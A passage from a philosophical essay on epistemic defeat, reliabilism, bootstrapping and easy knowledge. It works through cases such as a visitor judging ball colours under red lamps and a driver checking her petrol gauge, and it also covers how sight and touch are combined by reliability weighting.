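Beddor argues that, on Goldman's condition, some justified beliefs count as defeated and some real defeaters are left out. In an example of the first error, Harry sees a tree and believes that there is a tree in front of him. He is also very good at predicting what the philosopher Peter Unger, a sceptic in 1975, would then have advised anyone to believe. He admires the Unger of 1975 so much that he would suspend judgement about the tree if he thought about this advice, but he hasn't thought about Unger for a long time. Predicting Unger's advice is a reliable process available to Harry, and using it would make him drop his belief. Goldman's condition therefore implies that his belief is unjustified, which seems wrong.

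A reliabilist could require the second process to concern trees rather than Unger, but Beddor treats the prediction and Harry's obedience to it as a single process, which ends in an attitude to the tree. To meet the further objection that a process that only ever suspends judgement isn't reliable, Beddor invents Shmunger, who has true beliefs about mathematics, physics and history and is a sceptic only about trees. Harry's twin, Larry, would adopt whatever attitude Shmunger advised, which would give him many true beliefs and no false ones. A reliabilist could require the process to be reliable about trees in particular, but then Shmunger could be a sceptic only about birches seen from a certain angle. A requirement narrow enough to exclude that case would also exclude ordinary defeaters, since the storekeeper needn't be any good at judging the colour of this particular ball.

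These stories are far-fetched, and in *The Structure of Defeat*, Graham and Lyons think one could object to what Beddor counts as a process. But they concede that he has found a real flaw. A more ordinary case has the same structure. Suppose the visitor has forgotten that she has an exam today. Her memory is reliable, and if she recalled the exam, she would panic and stop believing anything about the ball. That surely doesn't make her belief about the ball any worse. A reliable process can lead someone to drop a belief through a silly further step, and Goldman's condition doesn't exclude such steps.

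Beddor's example of a missed defeater is less successful. Masha tells Clarence that her department will have a job opening. The department head, Victor, then tells him that the search is off. Clarence hates Victor so much that no amount of reflection could make him believe anything Victor says. He seems to have lost his justification, yet no process available to him would lead him to believe Victor. Beddor accepts in a later paper, *Reasons for Reliabilism*, that a reliabilist can handle this case by asking what a process is disposed to do instead of what would have happened. Clarence has a general process of believing people he has no good reason to distrust, and it is disposed to make him drop beliefs that they contradict. His hatred of Victor stops this process from working, much as packing material stops a fragile glass from breaking.

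The new wording doesn't help when someone discredits the defeater. Suppose the storekeeper is generally reliable and says that the lamps are red, but his assistant then tells the visitor, falsely but convincingly, that the storekeeper is a compulsive liar. She should be able to trust her eyes again. But trusting the storekeeper's word is still a reliable process, and she could use it by ignoring the assistant, so her belief remains unjustified by Goldman's condition.

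Baker-Hytch and Benton, in *Defeatism Defeated*, add two objections. Jane hears from a friend that the bank opens on Saturdays, and then a man confidently tells her that it doesn't. Unknown to Jane, he is a habitual liar. She has no reason to suspect him, so she should drop her belief, but believing him is not a reliable process. If the reliabilist describes the process more broadly, as believing testimony, Jane has already used it, because her original belief came from testimony too. The broad description does work for Jones and the visitor, because their original beliefs came from memory and sight.

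The other objection does apply to the visitor. She might be so stubborn that she would go on believing the ball was red even if she accepted that the lamps were red. No available process would then make her drop the belief, so her stubbornness would keep it justified.

Richard Fumerton thought the condition was also circular. Many of the processes that lead people to drop beliefs are inferences, and an inference from an unjustified belief presumably shouldn't count. If the visitor decided out of paranoia that the lamps were red, she would have no good reason to give up her belief about the ball. But then Goldman's condition has to mention justified beliefs, which it was supposed to help define. Some philosophers, including Jennifer Lackey, would say that even the paranoid belief is a defeater, because it makes the visitor's beliefs incoherent. Graham and Lyons reply that incoherence is a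 reason to give up at least one of the beliefs, and the paranoid one is the obvious choice. Similarly, irrationally believing that a tank of piranhas is a hologram doesn't make it rational to reach into the tank.

### Repairs

Graham and Lyons ask what the person would have been entitled to believe instead of what she would have believed. They call this entitlement a warrant. A person has a warrant for a claim if a process that is good enough to justify beliefs is available to her and would be likely to output that claim, working only on states she is already in. An output needn't become a belief. When someone looks at a familiar optical illusion, her visual system may still output that two lines differ in length, though she knows that they don't.

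On this account, the visitor has an undercutting defeater if she has a warrant for thinking that her warrant for "the ball is red" is inadequate. The storekeeper's statement gives her that warrant, however stubborn she is. Harry has no defeater, because his talent gives him a warrant only for a claim about Unger's advice. Warrants can also be more or less available. Chuck believes that he has never owned a weapon, but his parents once gave him Chinese throwing stars for his birthday. His belief loses much of its justification if three seconds' thought would remind him of them, but little if he would remember them only after concentrating for a long time and watching some ninja films.

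Beddor keeps the word "reason" and defines a reason for a belief as a state that some reliable process, available to the person, is disposed to turn into that belief. The visitor's experience is a reason to believe that the ball is red because sight reliably turns such experiences into such beliefs. Beliefs can be reasons for further beliefs in the same way, through inferences that usually yield true conclusions from true premises. Beddor then adopts Pollock's rules for how reasons defeat one another.

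Pollock lists perception, memory and induction as sources of reasons but doesn't explain what they have in common that wishful thinking lacks. On Beddor's view, the common feature is reliability. A false report can still defeat a reason that comes from a reliable process, because believing reports is usually reliable too.

An early version of Pollock's rules, which Beddor uses, deals with the assistant's accusation in stages. Every argument is "in" at stage 0. At each later stage, an argument is in unless it is defeated by one that was in at the stage before.

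| Argument | Stage 0 | Stage 1 | Stage 2 onwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ball looks red, so it is red | in | out | in |
| The storekeeper says the lamps are red, so the look is no guide | in | out | out |
| The assistant says the storekeeper lies, so his word is no guide | in | in | in |

The visitor's belief is justified because the argument for it stays in from stage 2 onwards.

Beddor also considers a harder version of Harry's case, in which Harry would copy the beliefs of Elijah, who is right about most things but thinks that trees don't exist. A process that is reliable overall would now produce the belief that there is no tree, so Harry has a reason to believe there isn't one. Beddor replies that Harry's past experience defeats this reason, because it supports the view that what looks like a tree usually is one. This reply works for Harry, but a small child with the same habit might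 have too little experience to draw on, and her belief that she sees a tree seems no worse than his.

Neither repair settles the case in which the storekeeper is in fact a habitual liar. The visitor's process is reliable if we describe it as believing people she has no reason to distrust, but unreliable if we describe it as believing this man. Whether his remark is a defeater depends on which description is right, and the problem of choosing one is known as the generality problem.

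*Reliabilism and Defeat* (2025) proposes a different change. Reliabilists judge a belief by how often similar beliefs are true, and they have usually counted beliefs as similar if their causes are similar. The paper would instead compare the believers' whole states of mind and the causes of those states, including any evidence they are ignoring. Suppose Una and Bianca are on Mars with a reliable thermometer. They take a reading and both believe it. Bianca then takes a second reading, which contradicts the first, but ignores it. Beliefs like Una's are usually true, but people who stick to one reading when another contradicts it are right only about half the time. So Una's belief is justified and Bianca's isn't, though the same reading caused both.

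For the visitor, the relevant figure would be how often things that look red are red when someone credible has said that the lamps are red. It may be low even though her eyes are working perfectly.

The proposal also lets similar beliefs differ in content, so it can cover faulty reasoning. Suppose a bag holds a hundred slips, half bearing theorems of logic and half bearing their negations. Someone draws a slip and believes what it says without checking. If she drew a theorem, her belief could not have been false, but it is still unjustified, because she could just as easily have drawn a falsehood and believed that. Likewise, the pilot who gets the hypoxia warning is in fact well and has calculated correctly, but her calculation resembles many unsound ones made by pilots who got the same warning.

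Counting ignored evidence creates a new problem, which the paper calls uplift. Suppose a woman believes, only because she dislikes a colleague, that his remark was stupid. She then gets excellent evidence that it was stupid but ignores it. People who have such evidence and hold such beliefs are usually right, so her belief would become justified, even though she still holds it out of dislike.

The paper's solution is to require two kinds of reliability. Most beliefs with similar causes must be true, as must most beliefs held in similar states of mind, and much the same explanation must account for both. Beliefs based on dislike fail the first test, and Bianca's belief fails the second. The demand for a shared explanation deals with the case of a woman who thinks a coin is fair, so expects it to land heads half the time, and ignores that it has been strictly alternating between heads and tails.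 The alternation also supports her belief, but for an unrelated reason.

This changes reliabilism more than the paper set out to, and it still lacks a full account of what makes two states of mind similar. Until someone supplies one, reliabilists have to choose the comparison partly by whether it gives the right verdict about Bianca, so getting that verdict is only weak evidence for the theory.

### Unreasonable knowledge

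These repairs are meant to show that the visitor loses her justification if she ignores the storekeeper. Lasonen Aarnio (2010), in *Unreasonable knowledge*, argues that the visitor could still know that the ball is red.

The argument uses a popular account of knowledge as safe belief. A belief is safe if the person could not easily have held a similar belief that was false. Suppose Suzy sees a red object in ordinary light and believes it is red. A trustworthy authority then tells her, wrongly, that a red light is shining on it, but she ignores this and keeps her belief. She could not easily have been wrong when she first looked, since the light was normal and her eyes were good, and nothing that happens afterwards makes it any easier for the belief to be false. She might easily have given it up, but then she would have lost a true belief without gaining a false one.

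One could object that Suzy is now following a bad method, since she trusts her eyes despite evidence against them. Lasonen Aarnio replies that even a bad method can be safe in the right place. A barometer that is accurate only at low pressure gives safe readings to someone who stays high in the mountains. Alternatively, Suzy's method might be a good one. If it is "believe what you see to be so, even when you have evidence against your eyes", it never leads to a false belief, because nobody can see that a thing is red unless it is red.

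Suzy still deserves criticism, because she can't adopt this method without also tending to believe what she only seems to see. Everyone who trusts their eyes has a similar tendency. It rarely does harm in ordinary conditions, but it does so much more often among people who have heard that the light is deceptive, since such reports are often true. A reasonable person would not adopt Suzy's policy, even though it works for her this time. Lasonen Aarnio compares her to a mountaineer who reaches the top by a difficult route only because she carried no spare gas and turned back very late. We are right to criticise how the mountaineer climbed, even though she succeeded.

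This also explains why most people think Suzy no longer knows. In ordinary cases, people know things because they form their beliefs reasonably, so asking whether a belief is reasonable is a good rule of thumb for whether it is knowledge. On Lasonen Aarnio's view, the rule of thumb fails in unusual cases like this one.

The view is harder to accept when the evidence counts directly against the belief. A man puts one red ball and one black ball in a bag, then draws a ball and puts it back 10,000 times. By chance he gets the red one every time, which has a probability of about 1 in 10³⁰¹⁰. Lasonen Aarnio thinks the man may still know that there is a black ball in the bag, provided he could not easily have switched to believing that there wasn't.

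Baker-Hytch and Benton defend a similar conclusion by arguing that nobody has a satisfactory theory of how such evidence destroys knowledge. They criticise the Bayesian idea that a defeater lowers a belief's probability given the person's evidence. If the visitor's evidence includes the fact that the ball is red, this probability is 1, and no remark about lamps can lower it. So the Bayesian has to restrict the visitor's evidence to how things appear. But the ball's looking red never favours "it is red" over "it is white but looks red", because the second claim guarantees that the ball looks red.

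In the storeroom under white lamps, for example, the probability that the ball is red is 0.20 before the visitor looks, and the probability that it is white but will look red is 0.02. After it looks red to her, these probabilities rise to 0.91 and 0.09. Looking multiplied both by the same factor, so Baker-Hytch and Benton ask how it could have given her knowledge in the first place.

A Bayesian can reply that the look has ruled out the 78 white balls that look white. The remaining alternative was unlikely from the start, so she has good grounds for confidence even though the look didn't count against it. The argument therefore gives little reason to reject the Bayesian account of credence. It is a better objection to the further claim that some probability short of 1 is enough for knowledge. That claim already has trouble with lotteries, where people can be almost certain that a ticket will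 lose but don't seem to know that it will.

Baker-Hytch and Benton argue against reliabilists that seeing in good light is about as reliable even if one ignores evidence that the light is bad. *Reliabilism and Defeat* answers that we shouldn't hold the good light fixed when we look for similar cases. Recent experiences should count for more, and many people who have heard such a warning were in bad light. John Hawthorne had made a similar suggestion earlier, and Baker-Hytch and Benton objected that it leads to scepticism, since a brain in a vat could have the same experiences as anyone else. The 2025 paper replies that such cases are too unlikely to matter, which seems a good reply. The remaining disagreement is about whether to ask what could easily have happened to Suzy in her ordinary light, or what usually happens to people with her evidence.

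Baker-Hytch and Benton explain the visitor's mistake differently. They suppose that people should not believe what they don't know. Anyone who accepts this rule should also follow a second one, which is to stop believing something once she thinks she doesn't know it, just as a driver should stop if he thinks the traffic light is red, even if it is green. If the visitor accepts the storekeeper's word, she will probably think she doesn't know the ball's colour. If she still keeps her belief, she breaks the second rule, though she may still be obeying the first. But a visitor who dismisses the remark never thinks she lacks knowledge, so she breaks neither rule. She seems more at fault than the visitor who accepts it, and Lasonen Aarnio's criticism of bad policies explains her mistake better.

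*Reliabilism and Defeat* also argues that evidence can undermine a belief even when the believer ignores it. Suppose a man believes a forecast of rain, looks outside and sees that it is dry, but still believes the forecast. His belief was justified before he looked, but it no longer is. Lasonen Aarnio could accept this, because the belief is false and so was never knowledge. A more serious argument is that if ignoring new evidence were harmless, ignoring evidence that one had all along should be harmless too, and people could justify almost anything by attending only to what supports it. And if Bianca still knows that her first reading is correct, she can apparently conclude that the second is wrong just because it disagrees. The visitor can't dismiss the storekeeper as easily, because a red ball would also look red under red lamps.

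These arguments make it very hard to deny that evidence can destroy justification. They are less decisive about knowledge, because a defender of safety can say that Bianca knows the second reading is wrong but would be unreasonable to rely on that conclusion.

### Two visitors and one joke

Suppose two visitors with good eyes look at the red ball in ordinary light, and the storekeeper makes his joke to both. One believes him and stops believing that the ball is red, while the other ignores him and keeps her belief. The first visitor no longer knows the colour, because she no longer has a belief about it. On the repaired versions of reliabilism, the second visitor's belief is unjustified, so she doesn't know the colour either if knowledge requires justification. On Lasonen Aarnio's view, the second visitor can still know it, even though she responded less sensibly than the first. Lasonen Aarnio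 says that "foolishness is sometimes rewarded" and accepts this result.

The choice also affects what evidence the second visitor has. Timothy Williamson holds that a person's evidence is everything she knows. If he and Lasonen-Aarnio are both right, her evidence still includes the fact that the ball is red, and she can use it to support other conclusions, such as that the label on the box is accurate. If the joke destroyed her knowledge, she can't use that fact as evidence until the storekeeper admits to joking.

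But both sides would advise the visitors not to ignore the storekeeper's remark. Neither visitor can tell just by looking at the ball whether the storekeeper is joking, and if they habitually ignored such remarks, they would be misled whenever the lamps really were red.

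## How an agent can find out that its perception is unreliable

The visitor has a reliability defeater because the storekeeper told her about the lamps. If he hadn't, she could still have found out that the ball's appearance was misleading her, for instance by taking the ball outside or by working out what red lamps do to white paint. Each method relies on another source of information, and its value depends on whether that source is open to the same doubt.

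### Catching a misleading look

A straight stick half under water looks bent. Someone who runs a hand along it feels no bend, so either sight or touch is misleading her. To blame sight, she needs a reason to trust touch more, such as the stick looking straight when it is out of the water. She also has to assume that she is seeing and touching the same stick.

The visitor can't feel colours, but she could use a light meter to find out that the lamps give only red light. She would then be relying on the meter's maker, and on her own eyes to read the display. Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, argues that every check on perception similarly relies on perception. Suppose someone says there is a goldfinch outside the kitchen window. We could look for ourselves, ask another observer or set up a camera, but somebody has to hear the observer's answer or look at the photograph. A very advanced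 ecology might let us infer that the goldfinch is there without seeing it, much as astronomers inferred that Neptune existed, but people would have needed observations to develop that science too.

This dependence isn't a problem for the visitor, because she doubts only how colours look under these lamps, and she can read black figures on a display as well in red light as in white. But she needs a check that doesn't share the fault. If a second visitor agrees that the ball looks red, his agreement isn't such a check, because he is seeing the ball under the same lamps.

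She could also carry the ball into the corridor, where it looks white. The two percepts now conflict, but she can call one of them mistaken only if the ball stayed the same colour on the way. Pollock's program doesn't assume that it did. When Fred looks red at cycle 1 and blue at cycle 30, the program concludes that Fred has changed colour. On Pollock's figures, each percept has a 1% chance of being wrong, so there is about a 2% chance that one of the two is. The chance that a property has changed is 0.1% after one cycle and about 2.8% after 29. A mistaken percept is therefore about twenty times as likely as a change of colour after one cycle, but a change is slightly more likely after 29.

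If the ball looks red again when she carries it back in, it is very unlikely that the ball itself changed. She has then learned that the ball's apparent color depends on the room, but to tell which room makes it look the wrong color, she has to trust daylight.

On Pollock's view, an agent must presume that things mostly stay as they are before it can discover things that don't, such as traffic lights. Trust in perception seems similar. An agent that starts by trusting its eyes can discover that they do badly in red light, but it couldn't discover anything if it started by trusting none of its senses.

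Testimony is the easiest method, since the visitor learns about the lamps without noticing any mistake in what she sees. She has to hear the storekeeper correctly, and he has to be honest and know his lamps. Philosophers disagree about whether she also needs a reason to think he is reliable before she may believe him. Barnett (2013), in *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?*, thinks she does, and calls those who disagree "credulists".

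She could also work out from the physics why looks mislead here. A white surface reflects whatever light falls on it, so under lamps that give only red light it sends red light to the eye, just as a red surface does. From this explanation she can infer, as she couldn't from a list of mistakes, that the problem is confined to the room and doesn't affect her judgements of shape. The explanation relies on physics that people learned by observing things in better light, and it assumes that her visual system doesn't correct for the lamps. Human vision does correct for many ordinary changes in lighting, which is why a sheet of paper looks white both at noon and by candlelight, so someone who knew only the physics would expect more mistakes than people make. To work out a figure for predictive accuracy, she would also need to know how many of the balls are white.

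### Roxanne's petrol gauge

All these methods check the suspect perception against something else. In 2000 the philosopher Jonathan Vogel described a driver, Roxanne, who checks her petrol gauge using only its own readings. The gauge is in fact reliable, but she has no reason to believe or doubt that it is. One morning it reads "full", so she believes that the tank is full. She notes that the reading matches the level in the tank, and concludes that the gauge was right. The next day it reads "¼", and she reasons in the same way. After many days she has a long list of successes and no failures, and infers that the gauge is reliable.

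Philosophers call this bootstrapping, and nearly everyone agrees that something is wrong with it. The visitor could do the same with the 100 balls under red lamps. She would look at each ball, believe it is red because it looks red, and count this as a correct perception. She would score 100 out of 100, although 80 of the balls are white.

Vogel blamed reliabilism, which implies that Roxanne's beliefs about the tank are justified because the gauge is reliable. Her beliefs about what the gauge reads are also justified, and she uses deduction and ordinary induction to infer from both sets of beliefs that the gauge is reliable. Adding a condition about defeaters doesn't obviously help the reliabilist, since Roxanne has no evidence against the gauge.

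Titelbaum, in *Tell Me You Love Me*, offers a more exact diagnosis, which is that Roxanne can't lose. He calls an investigation of some claim "no-lose" if it meets three conditions:

1. Beforehand, the investigator has no justification for the claim.
2. She knows beforehand that she won't end up with justification for denying it.
3. She knows beforehand that if the claim is true, she will end up with justification for it.

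In Titelbaum's example, the King of England has heard an unreliable rumour that Giacomo, a visiting jester, is a ladies' man. The King orders Giacomo, on pain of death, to tell the court about his conquests, truthfully if the rumour is true and with convincing inventions if it is false. The King therefore knows that he will hear tales of seduction either way. Suppose that Giacomo really is a ladies' man and tells the truth. A theory on which the King may simply believe him implies that the King can now justifiably conclude that the rumour is true. Titelbaum thinks this is absurd, because nobody should be able to gain justification by ordering favourable evidence.

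Vogel had doubted this kind of diagnosis, because the process by which a person knows that she is conscious seems perfectly good even though it could never lead her to conclude that she isn't. The first condition requires an earlier time when she could think about the question but lacked justification for the answer, and Titelbaum replies that there is no such time. This reply seems right, and it shows why the first condition matters.

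Titelbaum thinks a theory can exclude no-lose investigations in only a few ways, though he does not claim to have proved that his list is complete. One is to hold that nobody is ever justified in believing anything. Another is to deny that people always have justification for what follows from their justified beliefs. A third is to follow Crispin Wright, who holds that people are entitled from the start to accept that basic sources such as perception are reliable, and so have nothing to gain by investigating. The last is to hold that whenever people lack justification for a claim, they have justification for believing that they lack it. The King could then tell, after an evening of false tales, that he had no justification for believing the rumour. Since he knows that true tales would have given him some, he could infer that the rumour was false, so his investigation could have counted against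 it. Reliabilists will dislike this last option because they think a person may be unable to tell whether a source is reliable.

Burge, in *Entitlement*, thinks that the trouble lies in the induction and has nothing to do with reliabilism. He compares it to the reasoning of someone who notes that she believes Istanbul is more populous than Vienna, adds that it is, and counts this as a success for her beliefs. She may have excellent grounds for each belief, such as census figures, but the list shows only what she believes, not how reliable she is. Evidence of reliability has to come from checking each belief against something independent of it.

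Barnett objects to any diagnosis on which Roxanne is justified in believing the readings and goes wrong only at the end. Suppose her gauge has five positions. A gauge that picked positions at random would have about a one in ten million chance of being right ten days running. If Roxanne were justified in believing that hers had been right on all ten days, it is hard to see how she could reasonably remain undecided about whether it was reliable. So Barnett thinks she goes wrong on the first morning, when she believes a gauge she has no reason to trust.

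This doesn't mean that she should ignore it. Barnett's rule is that her confidence in a reading should equal the source's *expected reliability*, the average of the accuracies it might have, weighted by how probable she thinks each one is. Take a barometer that reads only "high" or "low". If she thinks it equally likely that the barometer is always right and that it is right half the time, its expected reliability is

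0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75

So if she thought the two readings equally likely beforehand, she should be 75% confident that whichever one she sees is right. Suppose she is 90% confident of each reading instead. Over many readings, she must then expect about 90% to have been right, which makes sense only if she has become 80% confident that the barometer is perfect. But she started at 50%, and all she has learned since is what the barometer read.

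Burge and Barnett each seem right about part of the case. As Burge says, Roxanne's list is worthless as evidence because she would have recorded only successes whatever was in the tank. But someone who fully believed everything on the list could hardly stay neutral about whether the gauge is reliable, so the best remedy is Barnett's, which is that people need a reason to think the gauge is reliable before they can justifiably believe its readings. This works well for gauges, which people can check before relying on them. It is harder to apply to eyesight, because a small child would need a reason to think that her eyes are reliable before she could justifiably believe anything she saw.

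Some philosophers are more tolerant of bootstrapping. Douven and Kelp (2013), in *Proper bootstrapping*, argue that fairly modest restrictions would rule out Roxanne's reasoning, and that banning bootstrapping altogether would be a mistake. *Is Epistemic Circularity Bad?* argues that if this kind of circularity were always vicious, nobody could give a good argument for the reliability of anything, even a car. It contrasts the harmless cases with using a crystal ball, which is obviously unreliable, to confirm its own reliability. This is a fair warning against condemning all circular reasoning, but it doesn't help Roxanne, who can't yet tell whether her gauge is reliable.

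### Easy knowledge

Stewart Cohen found a similar problem that can arise from looking at something just once. A father is about to buy his son a red table, and the son worries that it may be a white table with red light shining on it. The father answers that the table looks red, so it is red, so it isn't white with red light shining on it. Each step seems acceptable, but the father can't find out about the lighting this way. Cohen called this the problem of easy knowledge.

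The father's answer sounds wrong even when the son has no doubts. *The Problem of Easy Knowledge* quotes a later version of the case in which the son accepts that his father knows about both the table and the lighting, and is just curious how he knows. Cohen designed this version to rule out the possibility that the answer fails only because the son already has a doubt and so won't grant that the table is red.

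The storeroom example helps to explain why. Even under white lamps, the fact that the ball looks red makes it *more* likely that it is a white ball that looks red, so the visitor can't rule out that possibility on the basis of how the ball looks.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* explains why easy knowledge is hard to avoid. Cohen considers the principle that a source can give a person knowledge only if she knows that it is reliable. To prevent easy knowledge, she must know this before she relies on the source. But people find out that a source is reliable by learning that some of the information it provides is true. To do that first, they would need another source, whose reliability they would also have to establish beforehand, and so on until they ran out of sources. So it seems that we must either accept knowledge that is too easy or have none at all.

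Burge accepts some easy knowledge. He holds that a person who sees a red surface in good light, and has no real grounds for doubt, can correctly infer that it isn't a blue surface lit to look red, though the inference would not answer someone who did have doubts. Alston also allows that if perception is in fact reliable, people can justifiably conclude from its record that it is. But he admits that the same would be true of crystal-ball gazing, so the argument doesn't help anyone tell reliable sources from unreliable ones.

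On either view, the visitor can't dismiss the storekeeper's warning about the lamps by reasoning that the ball looks red, so it is red, so the lamps must be all right. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a reason to think a source is unreliable defeats every belief based on it, and an argument built from those beliefs can't remove the defeater. The dispute about easy knowledge is about people who have no evidence that their perception is unreliable.

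### What disagreement can show

Thomas Reid, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, said that using reason to prove that reason is reliable would be as ridiculous as asking a man whether he is honest. The man would say yes whether or not he was honest. But if he gives two incompatible accounts of where he was last night, we can tell without trusting him that at least one is false.

An agent can use its own percepts to put an upper limit on how reliable they are. Suppose it can't leave the storeroom and can check the balls only by looking at them. It numbers the 100 balls, looks at each one twice, and finds that 40 of them look a different colour the second time. If no ball has changed colour, at least one of the two looks at each of those 40 was wrong. That makes at least 40 mistakes in 200 looks, so the agent's colour percepts under these lamps are right at most 80% of the time. The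 agent can work this out without knowing which looks were mistaken. Pollock's defeater requires this kind of upper limit.

Agreement between two looks doesn't set a lower limit on reliability. If each of 100 balls looks the same colour both times, the agent may be right about all of them. But under steady red lamps all 100 look red both times, and if only 20 are red, both looks are wrong about the other 80. Repeating a look can therefore show that a source is unreliable but not that it is reliable, because repetition reveals only errors that vary from one look to the next.

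Burge points out that percepts sometimes carry signs that they are unreliable, even without a second look. A colour may be unstable, or the scene may contain cues that the lighting is too tricky to rely on, and the perceiver may then form no belief. So a bootstrapper who tests her own eyesight could in principle find evidence that it is unreliable. Burge allows that a long run without such signs might give a thoughtful person some slight extra evidence of reliability, provided that her perceptual beliefs are already mostly reliable and justified. Calling this evidence slight seems about right, since red lamps needn't produce any such signs.

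The evidence is harder to handle if the agent concludes that its eyesight is bad everywhere, because it read the numbers on the balls and the marks in its tally by eye. If its sight is as poor as the tally suggests, it may have misread the tally, so the worse the result, the less reason it has to trust that result. But this doesn't give the agent a reason to trust its eyes again. If its sight were reliable, it would have read the tally correctly, and the tally shows that its sight is unreliable, so the agent can still conclude that its sight isn't reliable.

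That argument uses the tally only to show that trust in eyesight undermines itself, so the tally doesn't have to be right. But the argument doesn't support any particular error rate, since a tally showing that the agent's eyes are wrong 70% of the time is only as reliable as the eyes used to read it. The agent should stop relying on its eyes without believing the 70% figure. If it can also touch things or hear other people, it can use those sources to check the tally.

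The visitor avoids all this because her evidence is only about how well she sees under the lamps. She checks what she saw there by taking the balls into daylight, and poor results under the lamps give her no reason to distrust what she sees in daylight.

### Ten balls under new lamps

Suppose someone installs a new kind of lamp in the storeroom. The visitor picks ten balls that look red under it, takes them outside, and finds that three are red. How often should she now expect a ball that looks red under this kind of lamp to be red?

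The answer depends on what she thought before the test. A convenient way to represent her earlier opinion is as a number of earlier cases, some of them correct. Then

expected accuracy = (earlier correct + new correct) / (earlier cases + new cases)

If she began with no idea how accurate looks would be under the new lamps, she could use a flat prior, which treats every accuracy from 0 to 1 as equally likely. In the formula, this prior counts as two earlier cases, one of them correct, so her estimate would be 4/12, or 0.33. If she instead expected the new light to be like any other, and gave that expectation the weight of 100 earlier cases, 99 of them correct, her estimate would be 102/110, or 0.93.

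| Earlier opinion | Before the test | After 9 right in 10 | After 3 right in 10 | After 0 right in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat prior | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| 100 earlier cases, 99 correct | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.90 |

Both 0.33 and 0.93 are below the 0.99 that Pollock's agent normally assumes, so by his rules either one gives her a defeater. But 0.93 leaves her percept with a strength of about 0.85, while 0.33 leaves it with none. On the second prior, even ten mistakes out of ten would leave her expecting red looks to be right 90% of the time, which seems absurd.

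The second prior goes wrong because it is based on the assumption that her accuracy in ordinary light carries over to the new lamps, and the test is strong evidence that it doesn't. The chance of getting only three right in ten was about 4 in a billion on that prior and 1 in 11 on the flat prior. So even if she began 99.9% sure that her accuracy would carry over, she should now be almost certain that it doesn't, and her expected accuracy under the new lamps should be close to 0.33.

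If nine of the ten balls had been red, the test would hardly have helped her to choose between the two priors, since the chance of that result was about 8% on the second prior and 9% on the flat one. She would expect an accuracy of 0.98 if she thought the old record carried over and 0.83 if she thought it didn't. To decide between these, she would need either more balls or a causal explanation of what the lamps do. How much an old record should count in new conditions is part of the wider problem of choosing between overlapping classes.

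A low figure may still be due to the stock of balls rather than the lamps. To find out whether the lamps are the cause, she should also take out some balls that don't look red. If every ball looks red, that is informative too.

### Sight, touch and confidence

People's brains adjust to unreliable senses in a way that resembles these calculations, though people don't usually keep tallies. Psychologists have studied this mostly by putting sight and touch into conflict. *Effects of Haptic Information on the Perception of Dynamic 3-D Movement* describes a classic experiment by Rock and Victor in which people grasped an object while looking at it through a lens that distorted its size. They judged its size mainly by how it looked. When other researchers blurred the view, touch influenced people's judgments more.

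In 2002 Marc Ernst and Martin Banks proposed that people give more weight to senses whose estimates vary less. They measured how much people's judgements of size varied by sight alone and by touch alone, then used those measurements to predict judgements made with both. *The effect of active hand movement on visually perceived depth direction* explains that they made sight less reliable by adding noise to what people saw, and that touch became dominant as the noise increased. People's judgements using both senses were very close to the predictions.

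*Visual-haptic integration with pliers and tongs* gives the formula. If σ is the typical spread of a sense's estimates, then

weight of sight = (1/σ² for sight) / (1/σ² for sight + 1/σ² for touch)

and touch gets the rest of the weight. Suppose a block looks 52 mm wide and feels 57 mm wide, with a spread of 2 mm for sight and 4 mm for touch. Sight gets a weight of 0.8, and the combined estimate is 53 mm. If fog increases the spread for sight to 8 mm, its weight falls to 0.2 and the estimate becomes 56 mm. The combined estimate also varies less than either sense does alone, and *Temporal representation impairment in developmental dyslexia* notes that the improvement is greatest when the two senses are equally precise. The spread then falls by a factor of √2, for instance from 4 mm to 2.8 mm.

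A 2026 review, *Predictive Processing in Sport and Exercise Science*, reports that two decades of research on perception and movement have supported the idea that people combine information according to its reliability. So a perceptual system can allow for its own noise without having any beliefs about it. This partly supports Pollock's policy of giving less weight to an unreliable percept instead of discarding it.

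But the formula assumes that each sense is right on average, and a distorting lens breaks this assumption. The lens shifts the estimates from sight without making them vary more, so sight keeps a weight that is too high. Red lamps shift perceived colours in the same way. The formula also assumes that errors in the two senses are independent, which *The Subjective Visual Vertical and the Subjective Haptic Vertical* treats as critical. Two senses that share an error will agree too often, like two visitors under the same lamps. Rock and Victor's result also suggests that touch may not reveal an error in sight, because if vision dominates the felt size, the person may never notice a conflict.

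Touch can also change which visual cues a person relies on. In an experiment from 2000, Ernst, Banks and Heinrich Bülthoff showed people surfaces on which visual cues, such as texture and the difference between the two eyes' views, indicated different slants. People also felt the surfaces, and the slant they felt agreed with one of the cues. Afterwards that cue had more influence on how slanted a surface looked, even when people didn't touch it. This is close to checking one source against another, but it happened within perception and changed how the surfaces looked.

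A person's sense of confidence is a less dependable guide to noise. In 2014 Ariel Zylberberg, Pieter Roelfsema and Mariano Sigman asked people to judge displays of many elements and rate their confidence. The researchers varied the strength of the evidence separately from its reliability, which depended on how much the elements varied. When the elements varied more, people were less accurate but more confident. The researchers attribute this to people not being sensitive enough to this kind of variability. The finding is compatible with the work on sight and touch, because a system can weight two senses correctly while the person misjudges the noise within one display. But it does mean that feeling sure of what one sees doesn't show that the viewing conditions are good.

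Things often look the same even after people learn that their appearance is misleading, as in optical illusions. The ball will look just as red whenever the visitor comes back to the storeroom, so she has to remember what she learned about the lamps.

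## Which statistics apply when several circumstances hold at once

In Goldman's barn example, nobody has warned Henry about the fake barns, and philosophers ask whether he knows that he is looking at a real one. Suppose instead that a farmer warns a driver about the fakes and gives her an accurate count. The warning gives her evidence about how far to trust her eyes, so the question is what she should believe.

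| Place | Structures that look like barns | Real barns among them | Predictive accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole state | 10,000 | 9,900 | 99% |
| This county | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| This ridge | 10 | 9 | 90% |

A structure on the ridge is also in the county and in the state, so it belongs to all three classes. The state figure gives the driver no reason to doubt her eyes. The county figure gives her a reliability defeater, because only a fifth of the structures there that look like barns are barns. On the ridge the defeater almost disappears, because only one of the ten structures there is among the county's 80 fakes. It could return if she narrowed the class again. For example, if two of the ten stand beside the road and one of them is the fake, only 50% of the roadside structures on the ridge are barns.

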